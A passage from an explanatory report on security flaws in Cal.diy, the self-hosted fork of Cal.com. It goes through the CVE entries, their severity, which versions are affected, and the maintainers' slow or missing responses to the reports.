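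CVE-2026-16624 could let another user with an account see booking data and, in some cases, video-call passwords. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026) rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, lists affected versions up to but not including 6.2.0, which implies that the company had fixed it by March. Exploiting the flaw requires assigning a notification to somebody else's team, so removing teams from Cal.diy may also have made it impossible to exploit there.

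CVE-2024-58354 concerns the scripts that automatically check proposed changes to the repository. A stranger's proposal could have run commands with permission to alter the project's code, putting everyone who later downloaded it at risk. The description in INCIBE's entry ends with "no patched version is available". This does not show that the problem remained, because the scripts are not part of the numbered versions that self-hosters install, and the entry links to a commit that may be the fix. The maintainers have not said publicly whether Cal.diy inherited the affected script.

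### The unanswered reports of May

According to all three May entries, the vendor "did not respond in any way" to an early approach, and methods of attack were already public. The US agency CISA assessed CVE-2026-9303, recording a demonstration of the attack and judging that it could not easily be automated (GCVE, 2026).

The timing makes the silence hard to interpret. On 24 April, nine days after Williams announced the handover, Eric-z (2026) reported CVE-2026-9304 to the vulnerability database VulDB in *Submit #812176*. VulDB accepted the report on 22 May, and the entry appeared the next day. Eric-z called the product "cal.com", but the published entry calls it "cal.diy". It isn't clear whether anyone wrote to the company, to the former interns, or to an address that neither was checking.

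Neither the company nor the maintainers appear to have publicly answered the statement. In June, Arawa's *CVE-2026-9304* still listed no solution or workaround from the vendor. The accusation comes from one side, but either group could easily have issued a public correction. Somebody at the company or among the new maintainers should have been reading security reports in April and May.

It is also uncertain whether the May flaws affected current code. The company tagged more than 200 versions between 4.9.4 and 6.2.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9303* (2026) lists only the five versions from 4.9.0 to 4.9.4 as affected, probably because whoever found the flaw tested nothing newer. The entries list no fixed version, so a self-hoster cannot assume that 4.9.5 or 6.2.0 is safe.

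The company may already have worked on the problem reported in CVE-2026-9304. The affected function is called validateUrlForSSRF, and SSRF usually stands for server-side request forgery, so someone wrote it to block this kind of attack. One of the fixes Williams described in April was for such attacks, but no public record connects it to this CVE.

### Two flaws in the latest tagged version

Two flaws affect 6.2.0, and operators who accept only tagged versions have no later one to install. The less severe flaw, CVE-2026-63768, is in the step that returns users to Cal.diy after they connect a video service. An attacker could use it to send people a link that starts at a trusted booking site but leads to a fake login page. VulnCheck's *cal.diy 6.2.0 Conferencing OAuth Callback Open Redirect via Unsigned State* credits George Chen with finding the flaw.

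Someone proposed fix number 29,681 for this flaw. OSV's *cal.diy 6.2.0 Conferencing OAuth Callback Open Redirect via Unsigned State* (2026) links to the proposal, but the link does not establish that the maintainers accepted it. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-63768 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) gave the entry's status on 24 October as "Deferred". The US vulnerability database uses that label for entries with no further analysis planned, so it does not indicate whether a fix exists.

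Williams had described a similar repair in April, when the engineers added a signed value to the process of connecting outside accounts. The July flaw involves an unsigned value in the same sort of process. The April repair may have missed video services, or Chen may have tested 6.2.0, which could predate the repair. The first explanation seems more likely, since nobody would have needed to propose a new fix if the current code already had one.

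CVE-2026-57858 is more serious. Someone who can edit an event type can hide code in its web analytics setting, and the code then runs in the browser of everyone who visits the event's booking page. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026) lists stolen login sessions among the possible results. The attack could also spread from one event to others.

The attacker needs an account on the server, so a consultant who is the only user of her installation is at little risk unless somebody gets into her account. The risk is much greater for a host that lets strangers register, or for a company where many employees manage their own pages.

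VulnCheck's *Cal.com Cal.diy 6.2.0 Stored XSS via BookingPageTagManager Analytics Tracking ID* credits the discovery to Ashton Richards. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026) dates the CVE number to 25 June, nearly seven weeks before the entry appeared. There is no record of whether the maintainers received a warning in that time.

In *CVE-2026-57858*, the security company SentinelOne advised operators to move to a release later than 6.2.0 "once available from the vendor", but none was available in November. It also suggested inspecting existing analytics settings, limiting who can edit events, and applying a strict content security policy, which restricts what code browsers may run. By default, according to the README, Cal.diy enforces the strict policy only on the login page and reports violations without blocking them on many other pages.

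Two OSV entries, *Cal.com Cal.diy 6.2.0 Stored XSS via BookingPageTagManager Analytics Tracking ID* (2026) and the one for the July redirect, contradict themselves about version 6.2.0. Their written descriptions include it among the affected versions, but their machine-readable lists end at 6.1.16 and mark 6.2.0 as fixed. This appears to be a conversion error, since the original data in both entries gives 6.2.0 as the last affected version. A scanner that relied on the lists would report a server running 6.2.0 as safe.

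### Whether the commercial product had the same flaws

Cal.com's hosted service shared code with the public repository before the split. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58355* (2026) uses a booking page on the hosted service to illustrate a flaw in the public code. OSV's *Cal.com through 4.7.15 Cross-Site Scripting via booking questions* describes the same flaw and adds that self-hosted servers with open registration were particularly at risk.

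The evidence on whether the closed product shared the flaws still present in 6.2.0 is indirect. CVE-2026-57858 dates back to version 2.1.1, so it was in the code for years while the company built its paid product on that code. The flaw is in a web analytics setting, which does not obviously belong to the core systems that Pumfleet said the company had rewritten. The closed product therefore probably had it too, at least until shortly before the split. VulnCheck lists only the self-hosted edition as affected, but outside researchers can no longer read the commercial code to check.

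Cal.com may have fixed one of the May flaws in its commercial product before the CVE entry appeared. According to GCVE (2026), CVE-2026-9349 involves the booking fields that record who cancelled or rescheduled a meeting. In April the company told customers that it had stopped certain booking fields from revealing an organiser's hidden email address. It did not give a CVE number, but the descriptions are similar enough that they may concern the same flaw. If they do, Cal.com's engineers may have copied the fix to the public code before the handover.

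There is no similar clue for CVE-2026-57858, and no public record of Cal.com copying any fix into Cal.diy after 15 April. The company can still read the public repository, including security reports and proposed fixes, but so can an attacker looking for places to test the hosted service. So when somebody reports an old flaw in Cal.diy, Cal.com has to check its private code quickly. People running Cal.diy have to wait for the maintainers to fix the flaw or fix it themselves.
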